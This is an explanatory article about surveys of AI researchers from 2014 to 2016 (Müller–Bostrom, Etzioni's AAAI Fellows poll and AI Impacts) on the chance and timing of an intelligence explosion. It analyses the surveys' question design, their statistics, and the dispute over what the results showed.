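# What surveys of AI researchers in 2014 to 2016 found about the chance of an intelligence explosion

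## What an intelligence explosion is and how a survey can ask about it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI, the improved systems improve it further, and capability or technology advances far faster than before. Nobody in the mid-2010s could test for such a loop directly, so people debating it often turned to the opinions of AI researchers. Three surveys published or run between 2014 and 2016 were often cited. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups of researchers and theorists. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then led the Allen Institute for AI, asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, one question. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed researchers who had published at two large machine-learning conferences.

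### Good's argument

The British mathematician Irving John Good gave the idea of an intelligence explosion its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. History of Information dates the article to 1965 in *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, while some later writers date it to 1966. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would be "left far behind". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to a 1951 text by Alan Turing, who expected thinking machines to overtake human powers soon after they got started, and to a 1959 paper by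 Good.

An intelligence explosion depends on machines repeatedly designing better successors. Suppose a machine takes twelve months to design its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The times are 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and any number of generations would fit within two years. Now suppose the easy improvements are made first, so that each generation takes 50% longer than the last. The times are 12, 18, 27 and about 40 months, and progress slows down even though machines do all the designing. These numbers are invented, but researchers do disagree about whether progress would speed up in this way. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, gave the 25 researchers they interviewed a definition in which each round is faster and better than the last, until the process no longer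 needs people. They also cite critics, including the AI researcher François Chollet, who think that diminishing returns or more basic constraints would prevent this.

Good's loop starts from a machine that is already far more intelligent than humans. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) start it earlier, when people build a machine of roughly human ability, which then creates something more intelligent. The difference matters for a survey because Good's definition does not cover the progress from human level to far beyond it.

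### Three claims

In a forecast reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He expected it to lead to an intelligence explosion and transform society in ways nobody could imagine. His forecast combined claims about timing, mechanism and consequences, and later discussion has often done the same.

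The date claim is that AI will reach human level by a particular year. Surveys often call such AI "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), though each defines the term differently. The gap claim is that superintelligence, machine intelligence that greatly exceeds humans in nearly all fields, will arrive soon after HLMI. The speed-up claim is that technology as a whole will start to advance many times faster.

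A person can accept any of these claims without the others. Someone might expect HLMI by 2040 and then decades of slow work, because each further gain takes more effort than the last. Someone else might expect superintelligence two years after HLMI but no general rush of invention, since drug trials and building factories would still take time. A third person might expect the speed-up without the gap, because a million copies of a human-level researcher, working day and night, could raise the pace of discovery even if no copy were much cleverer than a person. None of the claims requires a machine to be conscious. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who think people underrate the chance of an explosion because so many paths could lead to one, set aside objections about consciousness.

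### What a gap question measures

Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point. They then asked how likely it was that, within two years and within thirty years of that point, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". This is a gap question, meaning one that takes the date claim as given and covers only what comes next.

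Suppose a respondent, Maria, gives HLMI a 20% chance of existing by 2050 and a 50% chance by 2090. She also thinks that, whenever it arrives, superintelligence has a 90% chance of following within two years. She sounds like a sceptic if asked when HLMI will arrive, and also if asked when superintelligence will, since she would name a year in the 2090s. Researchers would learn that she expects a fast takeoff only by asking about the gap between the two. A fast takeoff usually means going from human-level AI to superintelligence in about two years or less.

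Maria's 90% is a conditional probability, the chance of one thing given that another has happened. Out of 100 equally likely ways the century might go, she expects HLMI by 2050 in 20, and superintelligence within two years of it in 18 of those 20. Her conditional probability is therefore 18 out of 20, or 90%, while her chance that both things happen is 18 out of 100, or 18%. A colleague who gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2050, and superintelligence a 20% chance of following within two years, would also put the chance of both at 18%. A survey question about only the combined outcome would not reveal that the two hold nearly opposite views about an intelligence explosion.

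Answers to a gap question don't show how respondents expect superintelligence to arise. A respondent might expect it within two years because AI systems will redesign themselves, or because engineers will add more computers. A high probability on the thirty-year part is weaker evidence that respondents expect a feedback loop than a high probability on the two-year part, since ordinary human research could produce superintelligence in three decades. A respondent who thinks HLMI is impossible also has to estimate what would happen if it existed.

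### Reading the figures

Suppose seven researchers answer the two-year part of a gap question with 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 90%. The median, or middle answer, is 10%. The mean is about 25%, because the 90% answer pulls it up. The interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the answers, runs from 5% to 40%. The median means that the middle researcher gives a fast takeoff a 10% chance, not that 10% of researchers expect one. In this group, one researcher in seven thinks a fast takeoff is more likely than not.

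Survey answers can vary widely. In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) asked people at a conference by what year there would be a 50% chance that human-level machine intelligence existed. The median answer was 2050 and the interquartile range was 2040 to 2080, but the latest answer was 3050, and some respondents thought such machines would never exist.

The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. If 40 people receive a questionnaire and 10 return it, the rate is 25%. If 6 of those 10 say yes, the reported figure is 60%, but the number who would say yes among all 40 could be anywhere from 6 to 36. Non-response bias is the error that results when the 30 who did not answer hold different views from the 10 who did. A higher response rate limits how large this error can be, but a low rate does not prove that it occurred.

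### The three surveys

| Survey | Fielded | Published | Invited | Answered | Gap question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller–Bostrom survey | 2012–13 | 2014 (short version), 2016 (full paper) | 549 | 170 | Yes: 2 and 30 years |
| Etzioni poll | March 2016 | September 2016 | 193 | 80 | No: asked when superintelligence would arrive |
| 2016 AI Impacts survey | May–June 2016 | December 2016 (web page), 2017 (paper) | 1,634 | 352 | Yes: 2 and 30 years |

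The first of the Müller–Bostrom survey's four groups received the questionnaire in November 2012 and the last in 2013, although people usually date the survey to 2014. The "2016 survey" and the "2017 survey" both refer to the same set of answers from the AI Impacts survey, which was the subject of a paper published in 2017.

The count of 549 is approximate because Müller and Bostrom reached one group, the members of the Greek AI association, through a mailing list of about 250 people. The 352 is the total for the AI Impacts survey, not the number of people who answered the gap question, because each participant saw only a random subset of the questions, as AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) explains. Of the three surveys, only AI Impacts' asked about the speed-up claim separately. Etzioni asked for a date, so, as with Maria, a late answer could come from doubt about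 HLMI, doubt about what follows it, or both.

### Polls and panels before 2012

Researchers had polled one another about human-level AI for forty years before that. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Respondents estimated how many years would pass before a computing system showed adult human-level intelligence. Müller and Bostrom print the answers as percentages: 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. These total only 62, so they are more likely counts of people. Counts would also fit the summary in AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, which describes the respondents as split roughly evenly between twenty years, fifty years and longer.

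It is less clear how Michie's poll came about. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, write that he polled the audience of a lecture series in London. The sentence that Müller and Bostrom quote from him mentions only the 67 computer scientists, and AI Impacts is unsure whether he ran the poll himself. The poll included a question on the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered thought the risk negligible, most of the rest thought it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". The question concerned what might follow human-level AI but not how soon, so someone who feared a takeover after a century of gradual change and someone who feared one within a year could both have answered "substantial".

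In 2006 the organisers of AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of the field's founding workshop, asked participants 39 multiple-choice questions over three days and collected the answers with wireless voting devices. They never published the results, but they gave them to Müller and Bostrom, who print three of the 39 questions. One was about the earliest date at which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 votes, 41% were for "more than 50 years" and 41% for "never". All three questions are about progress towards human-level AI or an understanding of the brain, and none covers what would happen after human-level AI.

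A year later Bruce Klein, an enthusiast for general AI, asked 888 people when AI would surpass human-level intelligence. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) puts the median answer between 2030 and 2050 and tentatively labels the participants as futurists. Klein's question asked for only one date, so the answers don't show how much time people expected between two events.

The poll at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, came closer. Its 21 participants gave dates for four milestones, which AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* lists as passing a third-grade school test, passing a Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human's), doing Nobel-quality science, and becoming "super human". They agreed that the superhuman milestone would come last or at the same time as the others. The gap between a person's Turing-test date and superhuman date does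 not show how likely that person thought a fast jump was. Someone who gave each milestone an even chance of arriving by 2040 and 2050 respectively might put the chance of a jump within two years at 5% or at 40%. Passing a Turing test also need not amount to matching humans at most work.

Sandberg and Bostrom ran their poll at the Winter Intelligence conference in Oxford in January 2011 and collected 35 questionnaires, about 41% of those possible. They asked for dates, for the kind of organisation likely to get there first, and for the ultimate consequences of machine intelligence at and beyond human level. Many respondents gave high probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Only one question included an interval, and it covered the time before human-level machine intelligence, not after. It asked for a milestone that human-level machine intelligence would follow within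 five years, and one answer was "An AI that is a human level AI researcher". Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating the results very cautiously because the participants were a small and self-selected group.

None of these polls is known to have asked a gap question. The nearest thing to a collective judgement on the explosion itself came from a panel of leading AI researchers that Eric Horvitz, then president of AAAI, convened in 2008 to consider the long-term future of their field. The panel met at Asilomar in California in February 2009, and AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 names, including Oren Etzioni's. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the co-chairs' interim report (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), records "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", meaning computers one day designing computers more intelligent than themselves.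 The report gives no vote, probability or time span, so readers can't tell whether the typical panelist put the chance at one in ten or one in a thousand, or whether the panelists doubted HLMI or the step beyond it. The group wanted to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, while some members asked for research to define "intelligence explosion" better.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides prepared about five years after the panel, Selman recalled that the panel's members had found the warnings about risk too alarmist and had noticed that these warnings came from outside AI. He wrote that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, chiefly because machine perception was finally starting to work. Müller and Bostrom sent out their questionnaire during those five years.

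## The Müller–Bostrom survey: four groups, four different answers

Müller and Bostrom wanted to know how much experts disagreed about the future of AI. Some people feared that superintelligence might arrive within decades, while others ignored the idea or treated it as science fiction. Earlier polls had questioned small samples of particular groups, so Müller and Bostrom sent one short questionnaire to four groups. They stressed that they aimed to "gauge the perception" of experts, and they advised readers to treat the results with some caution.

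### The four groups

The PT-AI group consisted of the 88 people who had attended Philosophy and Theory of AI, a conference that Müller organised in Thessaloniki in October 2011. They received the questionnaire more than a year later. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* describes the speakers as a fairly even mixture of philosophers, computer scientists and others such as cognitive scientists. Most of the group did no technical work, and Müller and Bostrom describe it as interested mainly in theory and often critical of claims that progress in AI will be easy.

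The AGI group consisted of 111 people who attended two conferences in Oxford in December 2012, one about building artificial general intelligence and the other about its impacts and risks. Müller and Bostrom hosted the first and organised the second. They announced the poll there and sent it out about ten days later. The vast majority of the group did technical work. They were also committed to the view that AI research should turn from narrow technical problems back to general intelligence, which only a small minority of the field was pursuing directly in 2012.

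EETN is the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, a professional body that accepts only researchers who have published in the field. Its roughly 250 members received the questionnaire in April 2013.

For TOP100, Müller and Bostrom took the 100 most cited authors in AI from the publication database Microsoft Academic Search in May 2013 and replaced those who had died. Most of the group did technical work, and many were in the United States. They were older than the average academic. The ranking favoured people with long careers because it counted citations from all years.

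None of the four groups is a random sample of AI researchers. Two came from events that Müller and Bostrom ran, so their members knew who was asking, while most members of EETN and TOP100 probably did not know either man. A few people belonged to more than one group. Müller and Bostrom sent each of them one questionnaire but counted the answer in each of their groups, so the 170 answers may come from slightly fewer than 170 people.

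### The invitation and the questions

Müller and Bostrom put both their names on the invitation and told recipients that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. In the letter to TOP100, they asked recipients to answer "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile or misguided.

Müller and Bostrom tried to keep loaded language out of the questions. They avoided terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which would have linked the questionnaire to particular camps, and used a new term, HLMI, for a machine able to do the work of most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The book title in the letter partly undid this, because anyone who read it knew before opening the form that the project was about superintelligence and its dangers. Every letter included the title, so there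 is no way to estimate whether it changed the answers or discouraged some people from answering.

The questionnaire was on one web page with one submit button. The first question was which research approaches, from a list including neural networks and robotics, might contribute most to HLMI. Müller and Bostrom put it first to make people think about what HLMI would require before they named a date. Respondents were then asked for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, with a box for "never". The gap question came third, and a question on the long-run impact on humanity came fourth. The form ended with questions about expertise and academic discipline, and a space for comments.

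Respondents answered both parts of the gap question, for two years and for thirty, from menus that started at 0% and rose in steps of one percentage point. The form, which Müller and Bostrom reproduce in an appendix, describes a machine that greatly surpasses "any human" in most professions, while the wording in the body of their paper is "every human". The two phrases most naturally mean the same thing here.

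### Answers to the gap question

Across all respondents, the median probability of superintelligence within two years of HLMI was 10%, and the mean was 19%. Within thirty years, the median was 75% and the mean was 62%. The medians differed between the groups, especially for the thirty-year period.

| Group | Answers | Share of all answers | Median, within 2 years | Median, within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
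| PT-AI | 43 | 25% | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 72 | 42% | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | 26 | 15% | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 29 | 17% | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 | 100% | 10% | 75% |

The two-year mean is almost double the median because some respondents gave much higher figures than the rest. Half of the answers were 10% or lower, so the other half must average at least 28% for the overall mean to reach 19%. At most about 36% of respondents can have given a fast takeoff an even chance or better, because a larger share would have pushed the mean above 19%. The true share could be much smaller.

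For thirty years, the mean is below the median, so the unusual answers here were low ones. Half of the respondents gave 75% or more, so their average must be between 75% and 100%, and the other half's average must be roughly 24% to 49%. On average, then, the more doubtful half thought superintelligence would probably take longer than thirty years or never come.

The thirty-year answers also varied widely, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean) of 35 percentage points. Answers spread evenly from 0% to 100% would have a standard deviation of about 29 points, so a figure of 35 means that many people chose numbers near one end of the scale or the other. Differences between the four groups can explain only part of this spread. If each group's mean had equalled its median, those differences would account for about a quarter of the variance, and disagreement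 within groups would account for the rest. A more exact split can't be calculated from Müller and Bostrom's tables, which don't give each group's mean or standard deviation for this question.

The median probability of a fast takeoff was low in all four groups, between 5% and 15%. A respondent who gave the AGI medians put 15% on superintelligence within two years, 75% on the following 28 years, and 10% on it taking longer or never arriving. For the TOP100 medians, the corresponding figures were 5%, 45%, and 50%. The groups therefore disagreed mostly about the 28-year period, which is long enough for human researchers to produce superintelligence without any feedback loop.

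### Reasons behind the numbers

Respondents were not asked for their reasons, but some gave them in comments, which the PT-AI conference published on its website's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* page. David Davenport thought that machines could do nothing in principle that humans could not, because humans are general-purpose learners, but that machines would outperform people through greater speed, memory and ability to communicate. Eray Özkural expected rapid progress once AI programs showed human-like cognitive skills.

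Others doubted the step beyond human level. One respondent said that even brilliant people are limited by how much experience they can absorb, and was not convinced that very fast computers could be better at being people than people are. Bridget Cooper asked what a machine could still learn once it was better than humans, "since we only learn from others". Pei Wang did not think general AI would necessarily reach or surpass human performance in most professions. He thought such systems would have very different experiences from ours and end up solving different problems. He could therefore give a low probability on the gap question and still believe that people will build general AI.

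A low answer could also come from doubt about HLMI itself. Tom Ziemke objected that the gap and impact questions forced "non-believers" to assume that HLMI would exist, which would make their answers hard to interpret. J. Mark Bishop, for example, could not seriously envisage a machine having the kind of understanding that would combine many separate skills into general ability. He wrote that this forced him to answer "never" to the question about dates and "zero" to the question about superintelligence. But the gap question asked what would follow if HLMI did exist. A zero given for Bishop's reason reflects doubt that HLMI will exist, yet it looks the same in the results as a zero from someone who expects HLMI in 2040 and no superintelligence for a century afterwards.

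It is hard to say how many respondents doubted that HLMI would ever exist. About 18% (around 30 people) ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" in the opening question. But in the date question, only 2 of the 170 chose "never" for a 10% chance of HLMI, 7 for a 50% chance and 28 for a 90% chance. Someone who thought that no method would ever contribute ought to have chosen "never" all three times. Ziemke complained that the opening question had no option for people who merely doubted that anyone would achieve the aim, so some of them may have ticked the strongest denial instead. Judging by the date question, few respondents were firm disbelievers, and most of the low answers to the gap question must have come from people who thought HLMI was possible.

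### How the mix of groups shaped the headline

The pooled figure of 75% is higher than the median of three of the four groups. The AGI group raised it. Its members were 20% of the people invited but gave 42% of the answers, because they replied far more often than the others. EETN members were 46% of the people invited and gave 15% of the answers. AGI and PT-AI together supplied 115 of the 170 answers, so about two thirds came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted.

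Without the AGI group, the median of the remaining 98 answers would fall from 75% to between 50% and 60%, because the published medians of the other three groups all lie in that range. Removing PT-AI as well would leave 55 answers, with a median between 50% and 55%. The two-year median is less sensitive to which groups are included. It would be between 5% and 10% without AGI, and 5% with only EETN and TOP100.

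A fairer summary might give each group equal weight, but this requires the individual answers, because the group medians don't determine the combined median. The four medians for thirty years average about 64%, but the combined median could be quite different. Suppose one group of three people answers 45, 50 and 52%, and another answers 60, 90 and 95%. The group medians are 50% and 90%, which average 70%, but the median of all six answers is 56%. If the first group instead answers 10, 50 and 88% and the second 89, 90 and 91%, the group medians stay the same, but the median of all six answers is 88.5%.

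Müller and Bostrom wrote that they had put the raw data on the project's website, but the results page on the PT-AI site now contains only a reference to their paper. From the four medians alone, readers can tell only that the equally weighted figure for thirty years is between 50% and 90%.

Pooling had a similar effect on the dates. The pooled median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040, the same as the AGI group's median, while the medians for PT-AI, EETN and TOP100 were 2048, 2050 and 2050. The AGI group expected HLMI somewhat earlier than the others and was much more confident that superintelligence would follow within thirty years.

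Bishop wrote in his comment that he suspected "an over-optimistic bias" unless the sample came from a broad range of engineers and technologists who actually worked in AI. In a 2017 post on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander welcomed the AI Impacts survey because, unlike the Müller–Bostrom survey, it "didn't oversample experts at weird futurist conferences". His description is only partly fair. The PT-AI conference in Thessaloniki attracted many sceptics, and its respondents' medians were much closer to those of TOP100 than to those of AGI. Most respondents to the survey were also computer scientists, 107 out of 170 by their own account. Even if everyone who answered from EETN and TOP100 was a computer scientist, at least 52 of the 115 respondents from the two conference groups were too.

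The AGI group's answers may deserve more or less weight than the other groups'. Its members had probably thought more about general AI than the typical Greek researcher or highly cited professor, which arguably makes their view of what follows HLMI better informed. But they had also chosen to attend a conference on general AI, and people tend to do that if they already think it feasible and important. Müller and Bostrom wrote that the group "appears already biased". The survey cannot separate the effect of knowledge from that of selection.

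Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlations between the approaches people chose in the opening question and the predictions they made in later ones, even though the groups chose differently. In the AGI group, 46% picked whole brain emulation, which means copying the workings of a human brain in software, while nobody in TOP100 did. This difference might have explained the gap in the groups' answers, because people who expect HLMI to arrive in this form have a particular reason to expect fast progress afterwards. Anyone with enough computers could copy the emulation many times and run it faster.

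### "In less than 30 years"

The abstract states that experts expect AI systems to "move on to superintelligence in less than 30 years" after HLMI. This is a reasonable summary of the AGI group's answers, which had a median of 90%, but not of TOP100's, where the median of 50% means that the middle respondent thought superintelligence within thirty years as likely as not. In the abstract of the short version from 2014, Müller and Bostrom go further and write of "an agreement among experts" on both the dates and the move to superintelligence. It is hard to see agreement in the thirty-year answers, which were more spread out than an even scatter across the whole scale. A sentence in the body of the paper fits the data better, reporting a low probability for a fast takeoff and "a significant probability for superintelligence within 30 years after HLMI".

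A summary that reports one group at a time avoids the pooling problem but can still overstate the result. Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was concerned with the risks of advanced AI, used only the TOP100 results in a World Economic Forum article, *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). He wrote that AI scientists expect superintelligence to follow HLMI "within the next few decades". The TOP100 group's median estimate was a 50% chance that this would happen within thirty years.

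The paper's conclusion also drops the gap question's condition that HLMI already exists. Müller and Bostrom write there that experts think superintelligence "is likely to come in a few decades". A respondent who matched the pooled medians would give a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 and a 75% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of it. If the second figure does not depend on when HLMI arrives, the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.75, or about 38%. Superintelligence would then arrive by 2070, 57 years after the last group received the questionnaire. For a respondent who matched the TOP100 medians, the same calculation gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, by 2080. Their full estimates for those years would be somewhat higher, because HLMI could also arrive later and superintelligence follow it more quickly. Neither set of answers clearly implies that superintelligence is likely within a few decades of 2013.

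### The impact question

In the last of the four main questions, respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run impacts of HLMI on humanity. The mean probability they gave to an "extremely bad" outcome, which the form equated with existential catastrophe, was 18% overall, with 24% in AGI, 18% in PT-AI, 8% in TOP100 and 6% in EETN. Adding "on balance bad" brings the totals to 31% overall, 36% in AGI, 35% in PT-AI, 21% in TOP100 and 19% in EETN. Means, unlike medians, can be averaged across groups, and giving each group equal weight lowers the "extremely bad" figure from 18% to 14%. An older summary of the results on the PT-AI site gives different overall percentages, but they add up to 110.

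The abstract's "about one in three" chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome also partly reflects pooling, since the figure for TOP100 was about one in five. Dafoe and Russell report in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that more than half of the TOP100 respondents put this chance at 15% or more, so the group's average did not come only from a few very worried people. Müller and Bostrom describe the split as one between "theoretical" groups (PT-AI and AGI) and "technical" ones, although they also say that the vast majority of the AGI group did technical work. The AGI group gave an "extremely good" outcome 28%, compared with 20% in TOP100, and put less probability on the outcomes between the two extremes, so it was not simply more pessimistic. The question asked about the impact of HLMI, so a respondent who expected no superintelligence could still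 have given a high chance of catastrophe.

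## The Etzioni poll of AAAI Fellows and the dispute over what it showed

In the Müller–Bostrom survey, 42% of the answers came from the AGI group, people who had attended conferences on general AI. According to Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Oren Etzioni wanted to test whether AI experts outside that specialty would be more cautious. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its Fellows on his behalf. AAAI names people Fellows for significant contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years, so they were more like the TOP100 group than a conference audience.

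The survey consisted of one question, which AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) reproduces. It gave the definition of superintelligence in Bostrom's book, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from scientific work to wisdom and social skills, followed by "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" This definition is more demanding than the one in the gap question that Bostrom and Müller had used, which required a machine to greatly surpass every human in most professions. A machine that beat everyone at surgery, law and engineering but had poor social skills might meet the gap question's definition but not the book's.

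Eighty Fellows replied. Walsh names Geoff Hinton, Ed Feigenbaum, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig among them, all leading figures in the field.

| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

AI Impacts was unsure whether the Fellows chose from these four answers or typed in numbers that Etzioni later grouped. Walsh writes that Etzioni offered only the four answers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who took part, has said he answered "more than 25 years", which fits Walsh's account.

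### Two Fellows, one box

Suppose two invented Fellows, Anna and Ben, answer the poll. Anna expects HLMI in 2050 and superintelligence in 2051. Ben expects HLMI in 2020 and superintelligence in 2050, after thirty years of gradual work. Both tick "in more than 25 years", since 25 years from the date of the poll is March 2041, even though only Anna expects a fast takeoff. If Anna instead expected HLMI in 2035 and superintelligence in 2036, she would tick "10–25 years", although her opinion of what follows HLMI would be the same.

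The six Fellows who chose "10–25 years" must have expected a gap of less than 25 years between HLMI and superintelligence, because HLMI did not exist in 2016 and they thought superintelligence would exist by 2041. Their answers are consistent with both a sudden jump in 2040 and two decades of steady progress. The answers of the 54 who chose "more than 25 years" put no limit on the gap. A Fellow who chose "never" may have doubted only that HLMI would ever exist, not that superintelligence would quickly follow it. The results are therefore compatible with any number of the 80 Fellows, from none to all, thinking a fast takeoff likely once HLMI exists.

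Etzioni also asked when superintelligence would arrive without specifying a probability. Müller and Bostrom had asked for dates at three levels of probability, but a Fellow had to choose one box to represent a whole range of possibilities. A Fellow might, for example, give superintelligence a 5% chance of arriving within ten years, a 30% chance in the fifteen years after that, a 45% chance of arriving later and a 20% chance of never arriving. That Fellow would tick "More than 25 years" whether they took the question to mean the most likely outcome or the date by which superintelligence has an even chance of existing, despite giving it a 35% chance of arriving by 2041. If all 54 Fellows who ticked that box held this view, the average chance of arrival by 2041 among the 80 respondents would be about a quarter or more, even though only 7.5% of them ticked a box that ended by then.

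### From 25 years to "no threat"

*MIT Technology Review* published Etzioni's article about the poll on 20 September 2016. He combined the answers "more than 25 years" and "never", which 74 of the 80 Fellows (92.5%) had given, and described anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. He concluded that predictions of superintelligence on the foreseeable horizon "are not supported by the available data" (quoted in Nature World News' *Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Walsh cites the article as *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, but AI Impacts, which consulted it in 2019, gives a milder title, *Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think*.

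The count is correct, and it is evidence against the claim that leading AI researchers expected superintelligence by about 2040. Most of the Fellows who replied did not think that was the most likely outcome. But Etzioni chose where to put the horizon and did not ask the Fellows how far ahead they thought anyone could see. If he had put it at fifty years, he could not have concluded anything from the same answers, because a Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 and one who expected it in 2945 would have given the same answer.

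Concluding "no threat" from the horizon requires assuming that people need not worry now about something more than 25 years away. Etzioni's own view seems to have been more moderate than the headline. Inverse quotes him as saying that malevolent AI is reasonable to think about in a "50-year-plus, 100-year-plus time frame", and reports that he considered the problem neither urgent nor imminent. A person can hold that view and still believe that superintelligence will be dangerous whenever it comes. Magazine editors often write the headlines, so Etzioni may not have chosen the stronger wording. But the headline was about whether experts see a threat, and he had asked them only when they thought superintelligence would arrive.

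Some Fellows added comments that hint at their reasons, and BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reprints three of them. One Fellow wrote "Centuries most likely. But not never", so an answer of "more than 25 years" could mean centuries. Another pointed out that the human brain is the product of millions of years of evolution. That Fellow thought programs could match people at single tasks, but that the world is not neatly divided into single problems. This is a reason to expect HLMI late, but it leaves open what would happen afterwards. The third called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" and compared him to Donald Trump.

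### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, wrote a reply to the article. Neither was neutral, since Russell was concerned about the risk himself and Dafoe was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed. *MIT Technology Review* published their reply, which now includes a response from Etzioni dated 2 November 2016.

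Dafoe and Russell argued that Bostrom's book had made an impact by explaining why superintelligence might go badly and why work on the problem should start well in advance. They added that Bostrom had expressly denied relying on any claim that a breakthrough was near. They were right about his argument, although his tone was more urgent. BioEdge quotes him comparing humans facing an intelligence explosion to children playing with a bomb that gives off "a faint ticking sound". But in the same passage he admits that people have little idea when the bomb will go off, so showing that an intelligence explosion will probably not happen before 2041 does not refute him.

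Their strongest objection was that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Müller and Bostrom had, and more than half of the TOP100 respondents gave a bad or extremely bad outcome at least a 15% chance. Etzioni's poll therefore could not support his headline, but this doesn't establish that experts do see a threat, since only 29 people in TOP100 answered and nobody knows what the 80 Fellows would have said to the same question.

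Russell then used himself as an example. He had ticked "more than 25 years", which by Etzioni's reasoning meant that he did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat, but he did. Bostrom would have had to tick the same box or come close to it, since he had written that the medians in his own survey left too little probability for late dates. One counterexample is enough to refute the inference that everyone who ticked this box was unworried, and Russell was a particularly good one because he had been among the respondents. But his case doesn't show how many of the 54 were worried, which could have been anything from one to all of them. Dafoe and Russell wrote that the inference would "presumably" surprise many other respondents too, but they had no evidence for this.

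They compared AI with climate change to show that a danger should not be ignored just because it is distant. By Etzioni's logic, they wrote, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of a warming climate. The comparison works against the claim that anything more than 25 years away can wait. It is weaker against someone who thinks early work on AI risk would be wasted, because scientists in 2016 could measure the climate and model its future, while nobody could examine a superintelligent machine or knew how anyone would build one. The disagreement then depends on how long the necessary research takes, which the Fellows' answers do not address. Muehlhauser had argued in his 2014 article for the World Economic Forum that the case for concern rests on the possibility that safety will need decades of research, not on superintelligence arriving within twenty years. If the research needs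 forty years and the machine is fifty years away, a delay of 25 years would be disastrous. If the research needs only five, the same delay would do little harm.

Dafoe and Russell also doubted that experts know how far ahead they can foresee. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Even a distinguished expert can be badly wrong in saying that something will not happen. Experts have also expected things too early, as Good did in his forecast for the twentieth century. If experts' dates are unreliable, that is a reason to allow for a wider range of dates, both earlier and later, in one's own estimate. It is also a reason to give less weight to any survey of experts, including the Müller–Bostrom survey.

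Finally, Dafoe and Russell remarked that Etzioni could equally have written the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". Sixty of the 80 Fellows chose a date rather than "never", so three quarters apparently expected superintelligence at some point. Etzioni's presentation obscured this important fact by counting the 54 who thought it would come late together with the 20 who thought it would never come. But "inevitable" is too strong, because the 60 would include Clara, who gave "never" a 20% chance, and any Fellow who gave superintelligence only a 55% chance of ever existing.

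### Whether the two surveys agree

Dafoe and Russell called Etzioni's results "entirely consistent" with those of Müller and Bostrom. They reasoned that more than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought it would take more than 25 years for HLMI to become even 50% likely. Superintelligence is harder to achieve than HLMI, so more than half of Etzioni's respondents should have chosen "more than 25 years" for superintelligence, and 67.5% did.

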